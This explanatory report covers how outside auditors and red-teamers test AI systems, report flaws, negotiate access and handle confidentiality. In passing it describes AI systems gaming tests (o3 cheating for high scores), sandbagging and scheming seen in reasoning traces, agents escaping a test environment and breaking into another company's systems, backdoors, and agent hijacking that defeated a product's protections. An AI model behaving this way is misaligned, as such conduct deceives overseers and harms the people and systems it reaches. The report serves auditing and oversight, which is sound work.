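# Third-party AI auditing and red-teaming: how outside testers find flaws and report them to developers

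## Who tests AI systems from outside, and what a flaw report is

In third-party AI auditing and red-teaming, people who do not work for the company that built an AI system examine it. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google test their own models before and after release. Government institutes, nonprofit laboratories, security firms, university researchers and ordinary users also test them, some by agreement with the developer and some without asking. Outsiders can rarely fix the problems they find, so much of the practice concerns what they have to prove, whom to tell, and how long to keep the problem private.

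In July 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the CAISI team found two weaknesses that could have let a skilled attacker control the computer systems the agent could access and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. The team at first thought the weaknesses were useless to an attacker because of the product's other protections. It later found that combining them with a hijacking of the AI agent itself defeated those protections in about half of attempts. OpenAI patched both weaknesses within one business day of the report, according to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*, which summarises the company's account.

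### Flaws, vulnerabilities and incidents

"Vulnerability" is the established term in software security for what CAISI found. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) defines it as a set of conditions or behaviours that makes it possible to violate a written or implicit security policy. The guide comes from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of Carnegie Mellon University, which has handled vulnerability reports for decades.

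Much of what goes wrong with AI systems involves no attacker and no breach of security. A chatbot may give dangerous mental-health advice to someone who asked in good faith, or a medical-imaging model may work worse for patients of one race. Researchers therefore use the word "flaw", which is broader than "vulnerability". *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which surveys twelve reporting systems and proposes a common one, extends the security definition of a vulnerability to policies on safety and other undesirable effects. As a working definition, a flaw is a reproducible behaviour or property of an AI system that breaks its stated policy or can cause harm. A jailbreak, which is an input that makes a model give answers its safeguards should refuse, exposes a flaw, and a consistent bias is a flaw even if nobody provoked it.

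An incident is an event in which harm, or a near miss, has occurred. A flaw can exist for months without causing an incident. This difference determines who needs to be told and how soon, so the FLARE-AI form begins by asking whether harm has already happened and whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw. Some terms still overlap, since the same paper defines "hazard" and "vulnerability" identically, except that safety engineers use the first term and security engineers use the second.

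A flaw report is a structured account of a flaw, sent to those who can fix it or limit its harm. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel recommend that a report identify the system, describe the behaviour and explain how to reproduce it, among other things. A screenshot on social media may alert more people, but the developer usually still has to work out which version of which product was involved, and under what conditions.

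### What outside testers do

An outside tester is anyone not on the developer's staff who looks for flaws in its AI systems. Outside testers do quite different kinds of work, and one organisation often does several of them.

In a contracted evaluation, an organisation measures what a model can do, or how it behaves, under an agreement with the developer. METR, a nonprofit that studies the capabilities and risks of advanced models, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol this way. OpenAI gave METR access to the final model and a "railfree" version, along with the raw text of the model's reasoning, a setup guide, and updated answers to a risk questionnaire (METR, 2026). Such an agreement need not involve a fee. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reported in September 2026 that METR had disclosed taking no payment from AI companies beyond the use of their products without paying the full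 computing cost.

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or break its rules to find weaknesses. CAISI did this with ChatGPT Agent, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government body, did it with OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. The UK AISI testing produced more than a dozen vulnerability reports, by TMCnet's count. In expert probing, which is less adversarial, specialists try a model on real tasks from their own field and give structured comments on its abilities, according to OpenAI's page about external testing. A working biologist can recognise a plausible wrong answer that a security tester would miss.

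In a review of methods, outside reviewers examine the developer's experiments more than the model itself. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, its staff tested whether a malicious actor could retrain the model until it crossed the company's own danger thresholds. METR (2025) reviewed the design and results of those tests, within a scope it calls intentionally narrow, and sent OpenAI 17 recommendations. A flaw in such a test matters because the developer may rely on the test to justify a release.

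An auditor checks a developer's claims or practices against a standard, usually with non-public information. The nearest current example is Apollo Research's four-month assessment at OpenAI, one of several new arrangements in which embedded evaluators work inside a developer with access to internal systems and staff. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the commentator Zvi, lists the four claims Apollo is to assess, including that training gave the models no incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. For now, "audit" has a looser meaning in AI than in accounting. Evaluators told NPR that no standards govern how they work with the companies or what their reports must contain, although several organisations have voluntarily adopted AEF-1, a list of minimum operating conditions.

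Bounty hunters look for flaws that a developer has offered to pay for. In the conference talk *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, Longpre said that Google paid $12 million in one year for reports on its software. Bounty programmes for AI flaws are narrower. Longpre and colleagues describe Anthropic's model safety bounty as invitation-only and note that many programmes exclude bias, fairness and misinformation.

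Uninvited researchers have no contract or promise of payment. They include academics, journalists and users who stumble on a flaw. The FLARE-AI paper cites an external audit, published in 2026, that looked for gender and racial bias in LinkedIn's ranking system for recruiters. The audit added to what LinkedIn's own evaluations had shown. University groups choose what to study, and their work covers a much wider range of subjects than that of the specialist laboratories.

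The specialists have come to focus on different kinds of testing. Most of the table below draws on a list by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, of who had tested one developer's systems before release. The entry for Transluce comes from ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, which covers agreements that OpenAI announced in November 2026.

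| Outside tester | Kind of body | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Nonprofit | Automation of AI research, sabotage, and "rogue replication" (a model copying itself beyond its developer's control) |
| Apollo Research | Research laboratory | Covert and deceptive behaviour |
| Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) | Security company | Evasion, simulated network attacks, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities |
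| SecureBio | Nonprofit | Biological risks |
| FAR.AI | Nonprofit | Resistance of safeguards to jailbreaks |
| Transluce | Nonprofit | Gaps in a developer's own tests of whether models behave as intended |
| UK AISI | Government | Cyber, biological and chemical capabilities; safeguards |
| US CAISI | Government | Cyber, biological and chemical capabilities; safeguards |

### Second party or third party

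Nearly every body in that table is called a "third party" somewhere, but most of their work would not count as third-party under the best-known academic scheme. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, classifies evaluations by their independence from the developer. First-party evaluation is done by the developer's own staff, second-party evaluation by researchers under contract with the developer, and third-party evaluation by researchers with no contractual relationship to the developer. Longpre and Appel concede that there are grey areas throughout this range.

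A tester under contract with the developer is a second party, even if it is a nonprofit or a government body. In his talk, Longpre gives UK AISI and OpenAI's red-teaming network as examples of second parties. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, done under a nondisclosure agreement, was also second-party testing.

Company documents use "third party" for any tester the company doesn't employ. In a survey answer published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI described METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as "independent third party labs". Its page on external testing lists evaluations, reviews of methods and expert probing as third-party collaborations, and *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (OpenAI, 2026) uses the same term. This is ordinary English and needn't be read as deceptive, but readers used to the academic meaning will assume that the developer had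 no power over the tester, when often it did.

METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol shows that an evaluation can be independent in its testing even when its independence at publication is doubtful. METR calls the work an independent external evaluation and says that it keeps control of its research methods, but the report opens with a notice that OpenAI's communications and legal team required review and approval of the text. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes a similar complaint about the November agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (a company that studies the internal workings of models). According to the article, in many cases OpenAI approves the members of the team and can choose which employees they speak to.

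The complaint is fair but incomplete, because the contract also gives assessors access that uninvited researchers don't have. ITPro lists source code, training data and intermediate versions of models among the materials OpenAI offered these assessors. Evaluators who take no fee can still have ties to the companies. METR has acknowledged that its need for unreleased models gives it a reason to stay on cordial terms with them. Readers can learn more from an evaluation's terms than from its label, especially the terms on who could withhold the text.

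### Coordinated disclosure and its fit with AI

Software companies were once unwilling to hear about security bugs from outsiders. This changed with coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the affected developers first and publishes after the bug is fixed or an agreed period has passed. CERT/CC has coordinated such cases since 1988.

The CERT Coordination Center divides the process into roles and phases. A finder discovers a vulnerability and reports it to the vendor, the firm that makes the product. If the vendor does not answer or many vendors are involved, the finder can turn to a coordinator, a neutral body that passes the report to every affected party. The vendor checks that the report is accurate, ranks it against other work and prepares a fix, which the finder may confirm. The parties then publish an advisory, a public notice of the vulnerability and its remedy, and customers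 install the fix. Until the advisory appears, everyone observes an embargo, which means they withhold the finding from the public.

The embargo exists because publicizing a vulnerability before there is a remedy helps attackers more than users. But waiting also carries risks. A leak becomes more likely as more parties know and more time passes, and someone else, perhaps someone hostile, may find the same vulnerability independently. CERT/CC considers it a strong reason to publish sooner if attackers are already using the vulnerability. The approach seems to work for software. The FLARE-AI paper cites empirical research finding that disclosure by outsiders greatly sped up companies' release of patches, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act now requires software manufacturers to have a disclosure process.

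AI testers have had no set routine for reporting flaws. At a workshop in October 2024, Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, contrasted his early career in penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a client's systems) with his later research on AI models. Penetration testing had rules on whom to tell about a flaw and when. For AI, according to Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024), his procedure amounted to writing a paper and putting it online. The lack of a routine is partly due to the field's immaturity, which may change with time, and partly due to the nature of the flaws.

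AI flaws are probabilistic. A conventional bug tends to reappear whenever someone repeats the same steps, but a language model can answer the same question differently each time. CAISI's attack worked about half the time. A developer who tests for such a flaw once and doesn't see it can't conclude that the report was wrong or that a repair worked. Longpre and Appel therefore recommend that reports on a model's outputs include how often the bad output appears. Knowing the frequency doesn't necessarily reveal the cause. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the testing organisation Humane Intelligence, told the 2024 workshop that the mechanism behind a harm is hard to identify in these systems, and that this makes mitigation hard too.

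AI flaws also tend to transfer from one system to another. Ruth Appel explains in Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) that systems with similar training data or architecture often share a flaw, and Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, point to earlier research in which jailbreaks for one language model worked on many others. Software products share components too, but it is usually possible to list the vendors. This was harder for the CERT Coordination Center when it issued a notice that every classifier trained by gradient descent, the standard method of fitting a model to data, is vulnerable to inputs designed to fool it. In *Why We Wrote This Guide*, the center's staff ask whom they should have contacted, since the inventors of the method had deployed nothing and nobody had a register of the products that used it.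 Transfer also complicates the embargo, because when one company fixes a flaw and announces it, this can expose the customers of another company that has not yet heard about it.

Flaws in AI systems are not always repaired the way conventional software is. OpenAI was able to patch the ChatGPT Agent weaknesses in a day, probably because half of the problem was conventional software. UK AISI's reports on biological safeguards led to engineering changes, stricter policy enforcement and retraining of the model, which is slow and hard to target at a specific flaw. Sometimes a developer adds a filter that blocks the bad output but leaves the model's tendency to produce it. As CERT/CC acknowledges, the provider of a hosted service can deliver a fix to most customers at once. But outsiders often cannot see which version they are using, so a finder who fails to reproduce a flaw a month later may not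 learn whether it was repaired.

### The case for outsiders, and for staff

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* argues that AI developers should adopt the conventions of software security. Longpre and colleagues name three obstacles: AI has no culture of reporting flaws, little infrastructure for disclosure, and no legal protection for third-party evaluators. They ask evaluators to file standard reports, and developers to run disclosure programmes and grant safe harbours, which are promises not to take legal action against good-faith testers. They also want a central body to route reports of flaws that may affect more than one developer's systems. Longpre says that people who find a flaw now tend to tell nobody, email a single company, or post on social media to avoid losing credit.

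Outside testers can cover more than a company's own staff. Longpre estimates that about a billion people use these systems, in dozens of languages, and no company's testing team is likely to include fluent speakers of them all, or enough lawyers and doctors. Thousands of volunteers can try more things than a few dozen employees, and can react quickly when a new problem surfaces in public. Outsiders are also independent, whereas companies, in Chowdhury's phrase, "write their own tests and they grade themselves". More staff would not change that. Bommasani and colleagues gave California's governor much the same list of strengths (scale, diversity, independence), but Bommasani, Appel and Percy Liang contributed to both documents, so the agreement is weaker corroboration than it looks.

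The size of the benefit is hard to estimate because developers hold most of the records that could be used to count the serious flaws outsiders reported and staff had missed. Longpre and colleagues surveyed reporting systems and found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors.

In-house testing has its own strengths, which the 34 authors, some of them from Google and Microsoft, do not deny. Employees know the product. They can examine a model during training, read the code, and test, fix and retest without negotiating for access. Outsiders may spot a new problem sooner, but only the developer can change the model. Secrecy also matters, because some details of a safeguard would help an attacker, and a transferable flaw becomes more dangerous as more people learn of it before it is repaired. The FLARE-AI paper acknowledges that a central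 store of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers, and its reporting form keeps no copy of a report by default.

Longpre concludes that in-house, contracted and independent testing complement one another, and the ChatGPT Agent case supports him. OpenAI credits the discovery to the CAISI team's combination of skills in cybersecurity and AI agent security. But the case gives less support to uninvited research, because the team also had early access to the product under a voluntary agreement and used it to learn how the system was built. A researcher without such an agreement would have started from the public version.

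## Setting the depth of access

Before testing starts, the tester and developer have to agree on what the tester may see and for how long. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a solid academic consensus that deeper access allows closer scrutiny, but researchers agree much less on how much access is enough. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls depth of access a central difficulty in outside assessments. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets out commitments for developers of large models, asks for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice.

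Access to a model is usually described in three grades. With black-box access, a tester can send inputs to the model and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probability the model gave to each word, or permission to fine-tune the model (train it further on the tester's own data). White-box access gives a full view of the internals. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats information about the model and time to test it as separate dimensions, and a developer can give plenty of one and little of the other. After OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*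 (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the three had seven pre-agreed questions and could not send prompts to the main model involved.

### From the public product to the company's staff

Anyone with an account can test the public product. This access is useful because the product includes everything the developer has added to the model, such as filters, tools and a system prompt of standing instructions. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that outside researchers and users often observe behaviour that may not emerge in controlled tests. But when the product declines to answer, the tester can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or a filter blocked the answer. Charnock and colleagues add that usage limits may leave too few results for reliable statistics, and that testing after release comes too late to inform the decision to release.

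A programming interface (API) lets the tester's own software send requests in bulk under fixed settings, so the tester can count how often a flaw occurs. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) described how o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, cheated on some test tasks to get high scores. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how an independent researcher later ran one of these tasks ten times and had a second model judge the transcripts. The second model marked all ten runs as cheating. OpenAI hides most of o3's reasoning, so the researcher saw only fragments of it, but the rest of the transcript clearly showed the cheating.

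Bulk testing still finds only the flaws the tester thinks to ask about. A backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off, can go undetected however many ordinary questions the tester asks. *AI Integrity* (2026) judges black-box tests unlikely to uncover even basic backdoors.

Developers can also give testers a model with its safeguards removed, often a "helpful-only" version trained to answer any request. This lets testers distinguish refusal from inability. If the helpful-only version fails at a dangerous task, the tester has some evidence that the model lacks the ability. If it succeeds, the released product depends on its safeguards to block that task. Testers can't use this version to assess the safeguards themselves, so a tester who has to judge both abilities and safeguards needs both versions, or a switch that turns the filters on and off. Fine-tuning can draw out further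 abilities that prompting misses.

A model might also detect a test and underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Reasoning traces, the text a model writes for itself before answering, sometimes reveal this. They can also show whether a model failed a task or declined to try. But the model writes the trace too, so the tester has to assume that it reflects how the model reached its answer. Charnock and colleagues list techniques for keeping traces faithful among the information a developer might disclose.

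Early checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during training, let testers find flaws while the developer can still change the model easily. But the model may change a good deal before release, so testers may miss flaws that appear later or report some that are gone by release.

Testers with white-box access can examine a model's weights (the numbers set in training) and activations (its internal signals as it runs) to look directly for backdoors and hidden abilities. Most of the evidence for these methods comes from models with public weights. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside tester who had tried white-box access on a closed model.

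Access can also extend beyond the model to the company's documents and staff. Auditors can use training records, incident logs and interviews to find gaps between a company's policies and what its staff do, which prompting the model will not show. These sources also guard against what *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls abstraction errors, where an auditor is right about one component and wrong about the company. For example, an auditor may find the flagship product well controlled while a riskier internal model goes unexamined. This kind of access remains rare. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that most outside evaluations have given no access to live internal systems, although the embedded evaluators discussed later in this report are an exception. Even with this access, an auditor who sees only what the company chooses to share can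 miss deliberate concealment.

### How much the internals add

Goyal and colleagues tried to measure the value of each kind of access by training small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors. They varied how much of the target model a probe could access, how many queries it could make and how large it was. They scored two of their three tasks on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

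In the first task, the probe estimated how differently a classifier treated two groups of people. Deeper access reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller probes. This makes sense because unequal treatment is a property of the outputs, and the main difficulty is collecting enough of them. The second task was to catch a developer who answered a query with the model's response to a different input. A probe that saw only the final prediction scored 0.5 however much data it had. Each further view of the internals helped, except the middle layer.

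The third task was to detect lies by four large language models. A probe trained on 3,000 transcripts with no access to the models' internals scored 0.90, slightly less than a probe trained on 100 transcripts with access to one internal layer (0.92). With 3,000 transcripts and one layer, the score rose to 0.98, and on average further layers added almost nothing. The average score of the probes with the most data and access fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies they had not been trained on, and for some kinds of lies more access lowered the score.

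White-box access is worth negotiating hard for when the claim concerns something the outputs can conceal. Otherwise, auditors' bargaining power is better used elsewhere. I would not rely on the exact figures.

 The classifiers in the first two tasks were tiny, and the probes learned about lying mostly from models under instruction to lie.

### What testers received for GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and described the outside testing that November in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Testers received early checkpoints, some of OpenAI's own evaluation results and, where they needed it, an assurance that OpenAI would not retain their data. Groups working on cybersecurity and biosafety tested the model both with and without its safeguards. Several other groups could read the model's reasoning traces directly. OpenAI says this let them identify cases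 of sandbagging or scheming that they might otherwise have missed.

By default, OpenAI gives assessors only models that it intends to release, and it grants deeper access when an evaluation requires it. The access listed for GPT-5 goes beyond that default but doesn't include weights, activations or fine-tuning, so all of it is black-box access in Charnock and colleagues' terms. It was enough to study what the model could do and, to a degree, whether it was hiding anything, but not to rule out a backdoor.

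### False negatives, false positives and the clock

Limited access can lead testers to miss a dangerous capability (a false negative) or overstate one (a false positive). Charnock and colleagues argue that deeper access and more time reduce both errors. Their case is stronger on false negatives, because it draws on studies in which attacks on a model's internals exposed behaviour that prompting had not. On false positives, they reason that testers with more time and context can rerun odd results, but they offer no measured example.

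A model that cheats on a task can get a score it didn't earn, so a tester who sees only the scores may overrate its ability. When METR tested o3, it caught this on one set of tasks by reading the runs with suspiciously high scores. It then read every run in the three groups of tasks where cheating had turned up, and found far more. The first check had missed many attempts to cheat because they failed and left the score low, and finding them took many more hours of reading.

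Testers often lack time. The EU Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that the outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. They write that testers with three weeks or less can usually find only the obvious vulnerabilities, and have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones.

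METR ran into this limit with o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, and published its results on 16 April 2025. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR's complaint that the evaluation was "conducted in a relatively short time". METR had tried the models only with simple scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. It expected that more effort would produce higher scores, so its figures were lower bounds on what the models could do. In the system card for the same models, OpenAI concluded that neither reached its "High" threshold for biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. METR's results do not contradict that conclusion, but they can't confirm it, because a lower bound can't show that a model falls short of a threshold.

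### The security risks of letting testers in

Developers have reasons to limit testers' access, since a tester's copy of a model can leak, as can notes on how to defeat its safeguards. In May 2026 the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, published a matrix that rates the security risks of different types of access. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, built it from three workshops and consultations with 39 experts in all. They rate a risk as high when the access is a primary means of attack, without which the attack would be much harder. The table below gives the high ratings and some of the controls the paper lists for those risks.

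| Type of access | Risks with a high rating | Matching controls |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Bypass of safeguards | Time-limited testing window; disclosure agreement |
| Internals, read only | Model theft; accidental exposure | Secure enclaves; environments that block export |
| Internals, with power to modify | Tampering; bypass of safeguards; misuse for real harm; access that outlasts the test | Sandboxed fine-tuning; vetting of testers; credentials that expire automatically |
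| Configuration | None | |
| Training data | Reconstruction of the developer's methods; accidental exposure | Need-to-know approval; data-loss prevention tools |
| Evaluation data and results | Accidental exposure | Secure handling; duty to report leaks |
| Tools and connected systems | Access that outlasts the test | Automatic expiry; closing checklist |
| Computing infrastructure | Stolen credentials; access that outlasts the test | Hardware security keys; least privilege |

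Access that lets testers modify a model carries the most risk. But the paper's table of controls has no row for tampering with the model, the risk most specific to this access, so a developer has to use measures listed in other rows, such as sandboxed fine-tuning.

Google funded the work, and staff of AI developers took part in the workshops. A company that controls access has an interest in seeing the dangers of access well documented, but Hurel and colleagues argue against blanket restrictions. The evidence is a bigger limitation. They call the ratings indicative, and most of their real-world examples involve ordinary criminals, customers or employees. The example closest to outside testing is from 2023, when Meta gave approved researchers its LLaMA model and the full weights ended up on a public file-sharing network. The matrix also has no column for the flaws that go unfound when a developer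 refuses access.

Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks. For instance, a developer can offer some white-box tools through an API, so that the weights never leave its servers. Secure enclaves, protected hardware that keeps both the model and the tester's questions private, are less mature. Brundage and colleagues report a trial involving Anthropic and UK AISI, but only on small systems not in production.

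### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit need to know how much confidence the auditors' access justifies. Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in January 2026 to indicate this.

| Level | Time and access | What an auditor can conclude | What can still escape | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; API access to several versions, some internal information | Standard tests of one system found no glaring problem | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; gaps between documents and practice; any concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
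| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, safety documents, staff interviews | The company's own tests reproduce, and it followed its release rules in the cases examined | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years; white-box access, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | No undisclosed training run exceeds an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
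| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | The company complies even if it is trying to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The step from AAL-2 to AAL-3 matters most for a sceptical reader, because at the lower two levels the auditor can catch mistakes and carelessness but largely assumes that the company is honest. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 now as the minimum for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Their summary describes both AAL-3 and AAL-4 as not yet feasible, but a later section calls AAL-3 at least "very difficult" and only AAL-4 "infeasible". They thought that with heavy investment, AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027.

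They consider the costs very uncertain. Several of the paper's authors also work for organisations that would carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have an interest in the demand for auditing, much as Google has an interest in the security of its models.

These levels are easy to confuse with the access levels AL1 to AL3 that Charnock and colleagues propose, which describe what a tester receives rather than how sure the tester can be. Sources also assign the same item to different levels. Brundage and colleagues include the model's raw word scores in AAL-1, whereas Charnock and colleagues class them as grey-box. RUSI adopts AL1 to AL3 but moves raw reasoning traces from the first level to the second. An access agreement should therefore list each item by name.

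### Matching access to the claim

The following procedure combines these sources into steps that a tester can take before signing an agreement and while writing up the result.

1. Write the claim so that a test could refute it, and name the version and configuration. "The model is safe" is untestable. "The released product refuses requests for working exploit code" is a claim that a tester can check.
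2. Work out what kind of claim it is. A claim that the product *won't* do something calls for the product as customers get it. A claim that the model *can't* do it calls for a version without safeguards, and for fine-tuning if customers can fine-tune. If the claim is that the model isn't hiding an ability, ask for reasoning traces and, where possible, internals. A claim about the company's conduct needs documents and staff.
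3. Ask for the least access that could prove the claim false, and negotiate over substitutes. More queries can make up for missing internals in a fairness audit. Word probabilities can partly make up for a short schedule, because they give steadier estimates from fewer samples. Neither is a reliable substitute for internals in a search for backdoors.
4. Agree on security controls for each item of access, including the date on which it ends.
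5. If the developer refuses something essential, narrow the claim or decline to reach a conclusion. Brundage and colleagues would go further: when a company refuses without adequate justification, they want auditors to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditing standards already allow.
6. Keep an access record and publish it with the result, which the confidentiality terms must permit. It should give the dates, the versions tested, the number of runs, each request that the developer refused and its reason, and whether anyone confirmed that the tested version matches the released one.

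The record should also separate what the tester verified from what the developer asserted. For example, Charnock and colleagues report that in one evaluation, OpenAI attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. The record should attribute that claim to OpenAI.

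## Negotiating confidentiality, payment and the right to publish

A tester can publish its results, or even a record of the access it was given, only if its contract with the developer allows this. Developers share unreleased models under nondisclosure agreements, which can also settle who owns the results and who may block their publication. Payment belongs in the same negotiation, because a tester who depends on the developer for money or access may hesitate to use its contractual rights.

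### What OpenAI's contracts keep confidential

In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with testers who examine models before release. It describes the excerpts as illustrative, so any one tester's contract may differ. In some excerpts the tester is a "supplier", while in another the tester is a "researcher" and the definitions are different. The excerpts probably come from two kinds of contract, and the researcher terms give testers more freedom to publish.

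Under the supplier terms, confidential information includes anything about OpenAI's business, products or technology that the tester learns through the work. It also includes the terms of the contract and the tester's own "work product", meaning what the tester creates or discovers. Information can be confidential even if OpenAI does not mark it as secret. The exceptions are information that is already public, that the tester already had, or that the tester lawfully got from someone else. The tester must hold everything else in strict confidence and may use it only for the contracted work.

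Outputs of "Non-Public Models" are also confidential, as is anything the tester creates or discovers by using them. A model counts as non-public if OpenAI has not released it to the general public by the tester's proposed publication date. The definition covers individual versions and snapshots, so an unreleased early checkpoint or version without safeguards stays non-public even after the finished model comes out, and results from the most revealing access tend to be the hardest to publish.

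The supplier terms let the tester use its work product for noncommercial research, teaching and academic publication. A security company that wants to cite its findings in marketing would need a further agreement. The tester may not disclose confidential information without OpenAI's advance written permission, and it must submit any text for written approval before publishing or disclosing it, even if the text contains nothing confidential. The excerpts give no grounds for refusal and no deadline for OpenAI's answer, so a tester who gets no reply may not publish.

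As an exception, the researcher terms allow a noncommercial research publication to include, without prior approval, results from a version that OpenAI has made generally available. The exception does not cover results from any other version.

The researcher terms also end the duty of confidentiality two years after the information is disclosed, so each document may have its own expiry date. It is less clear when the two years begin for something the tester discovered rather than received from OpenAI. Trade secrets stay confidential for as long as they remain trade secrets, and the excerpt contains no procedure for deciding what qualifies. A developer could plausibly claim that a training method or the design of a safeguard is a trade secret. That would be harder to argue for a chatbot's wrong answer to a patient, although the tester might need the training method to explain the answer.

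### Whom the tester may tell

In an imagined case, a nonprofit tests a checkpoint of an unreleased OpenAI model in March. In 12 of 50 conversations in Swahili, the model recommends a painkiller dose that is too large for a child. The nonprofit tells OpenAI, which releases a later version of the model in May. The nonprofit also suspects that another company's chatbot has the same flaw.

| What the tester wants to do | Supplier terms | Researcher terms |
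|---|---|---|
| Publish the March result before the release | Needs written approval | Needs written approval |
| Publish the March result after the release | Needs written approval, because the checkpoint itself is still unreleased | Needs written approval until two years have passed |
| Publish a new test of the released version | Needs written approval if the test is part of the contracted work | Free to do so in a noncommercial research publication |
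| Tell the other company about the March result | Needs OpenAI's permission | Needs OpenAI's permission |
| Tell a government body about the March result | Needs OpenAI's permission | Needs OpenAI's permission, unless a law or court order requires disclosure |

Under the published wording, a tester can't volunteer a warning to a government. Even when the law compels disclosure, the researcher terms require the tester to try diligently to limit it and to let OpenAI take part in the proceeding. A complete contract may contain exceptions that the excerpts omit, and a statute may protect some disclosures regardless of the contract.

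The tester could try to avoid the problem by testing the other company's public chatbot and reporting only what it finds there, which would disclose nothing about OpenAI. But the supplier terms also restrict how the tester uses confidential information, and a strict reader might object that the tester used the March result to decide where to look. A colleague who had never seen that result would be in a stronger position, because the researcher terms exempt information developed independently by people without access to the developer's secrets, provided the tester can document this.

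Some organisations already keep their staff apart in this way, mainly to prevent leaks. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see its outputs, and they refer to it by an animal codename even among themselves. METR also trains staff to handle awkward questions, because even confirming that it does *not* have access to one model can help people work out by elimination which models it does have.

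These precautions leave the people who have seen the most unreleased models among the least free to correct mistaken claims about them. Under METR's policy, for example, staff may not comment on AI companies on the basis of non-public information, and METR asks them to avoid blanket statements, such as saying that no company is close to a given ability. They can still make specific points that public evidence supports.

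### Review for accuracy, or a veto

OpenAI says it reviews and approves testers' publications to protect confidential information and ensure factual accuracy. It lists METR's and Irregular's reports on GPT-5 and Apollo Research's report on the earlier model o1 as work published after such a review. These examples show that testers can get approval, but not how often OpenAI refused it or what testers removed to get it. The supplier terms give the company more power than its stated purposes require.

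A contract may give the developer a right to review the tester's report and point out errors, or a veto over its publication. Under a right of review, the tester may still publish if the two sides disagree when the review period ends. If the tester must instead wait for the developer's consent, the developer has a veto, even if the clause is headed "accuracy review".

A developer's right to remove confidential information can have the same effect. Under the supplier terms, all of the tester's work product is confidential, so a developer with this right could remove the finding itself. Negotiating the publication clause won't help much if the definition of confidential information stays that broad.

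A contract can use a short list of secrets and a review deadline to protect confidential material without letting the developer block publication. For example, the developer might have ten working days to identify factual errors and any material on the list. The list could cover model weights, training data and details that would help someone defeat a safeguard, but not the existence, frequency or severity of a flaw. The tester would correct the errors it accepted and print the developer's reply on points still in dispute. After ten working days, the tester could publish whether or not the developer had answered. If the developer needs time for a repair, the contract should provide for a separate embargo with its own end date.

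METR came close to this arrangement in early 2026, when it assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies had no right to approve the public report. They received a courtesy draft one week before the planned publication date, and METR made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. But each company could redact or anonymise non-public facts about itself. It could also leave the project without public notice at any point before it approved the use of those facts, so it could keep a bad result about itself out of the report even without a veto.

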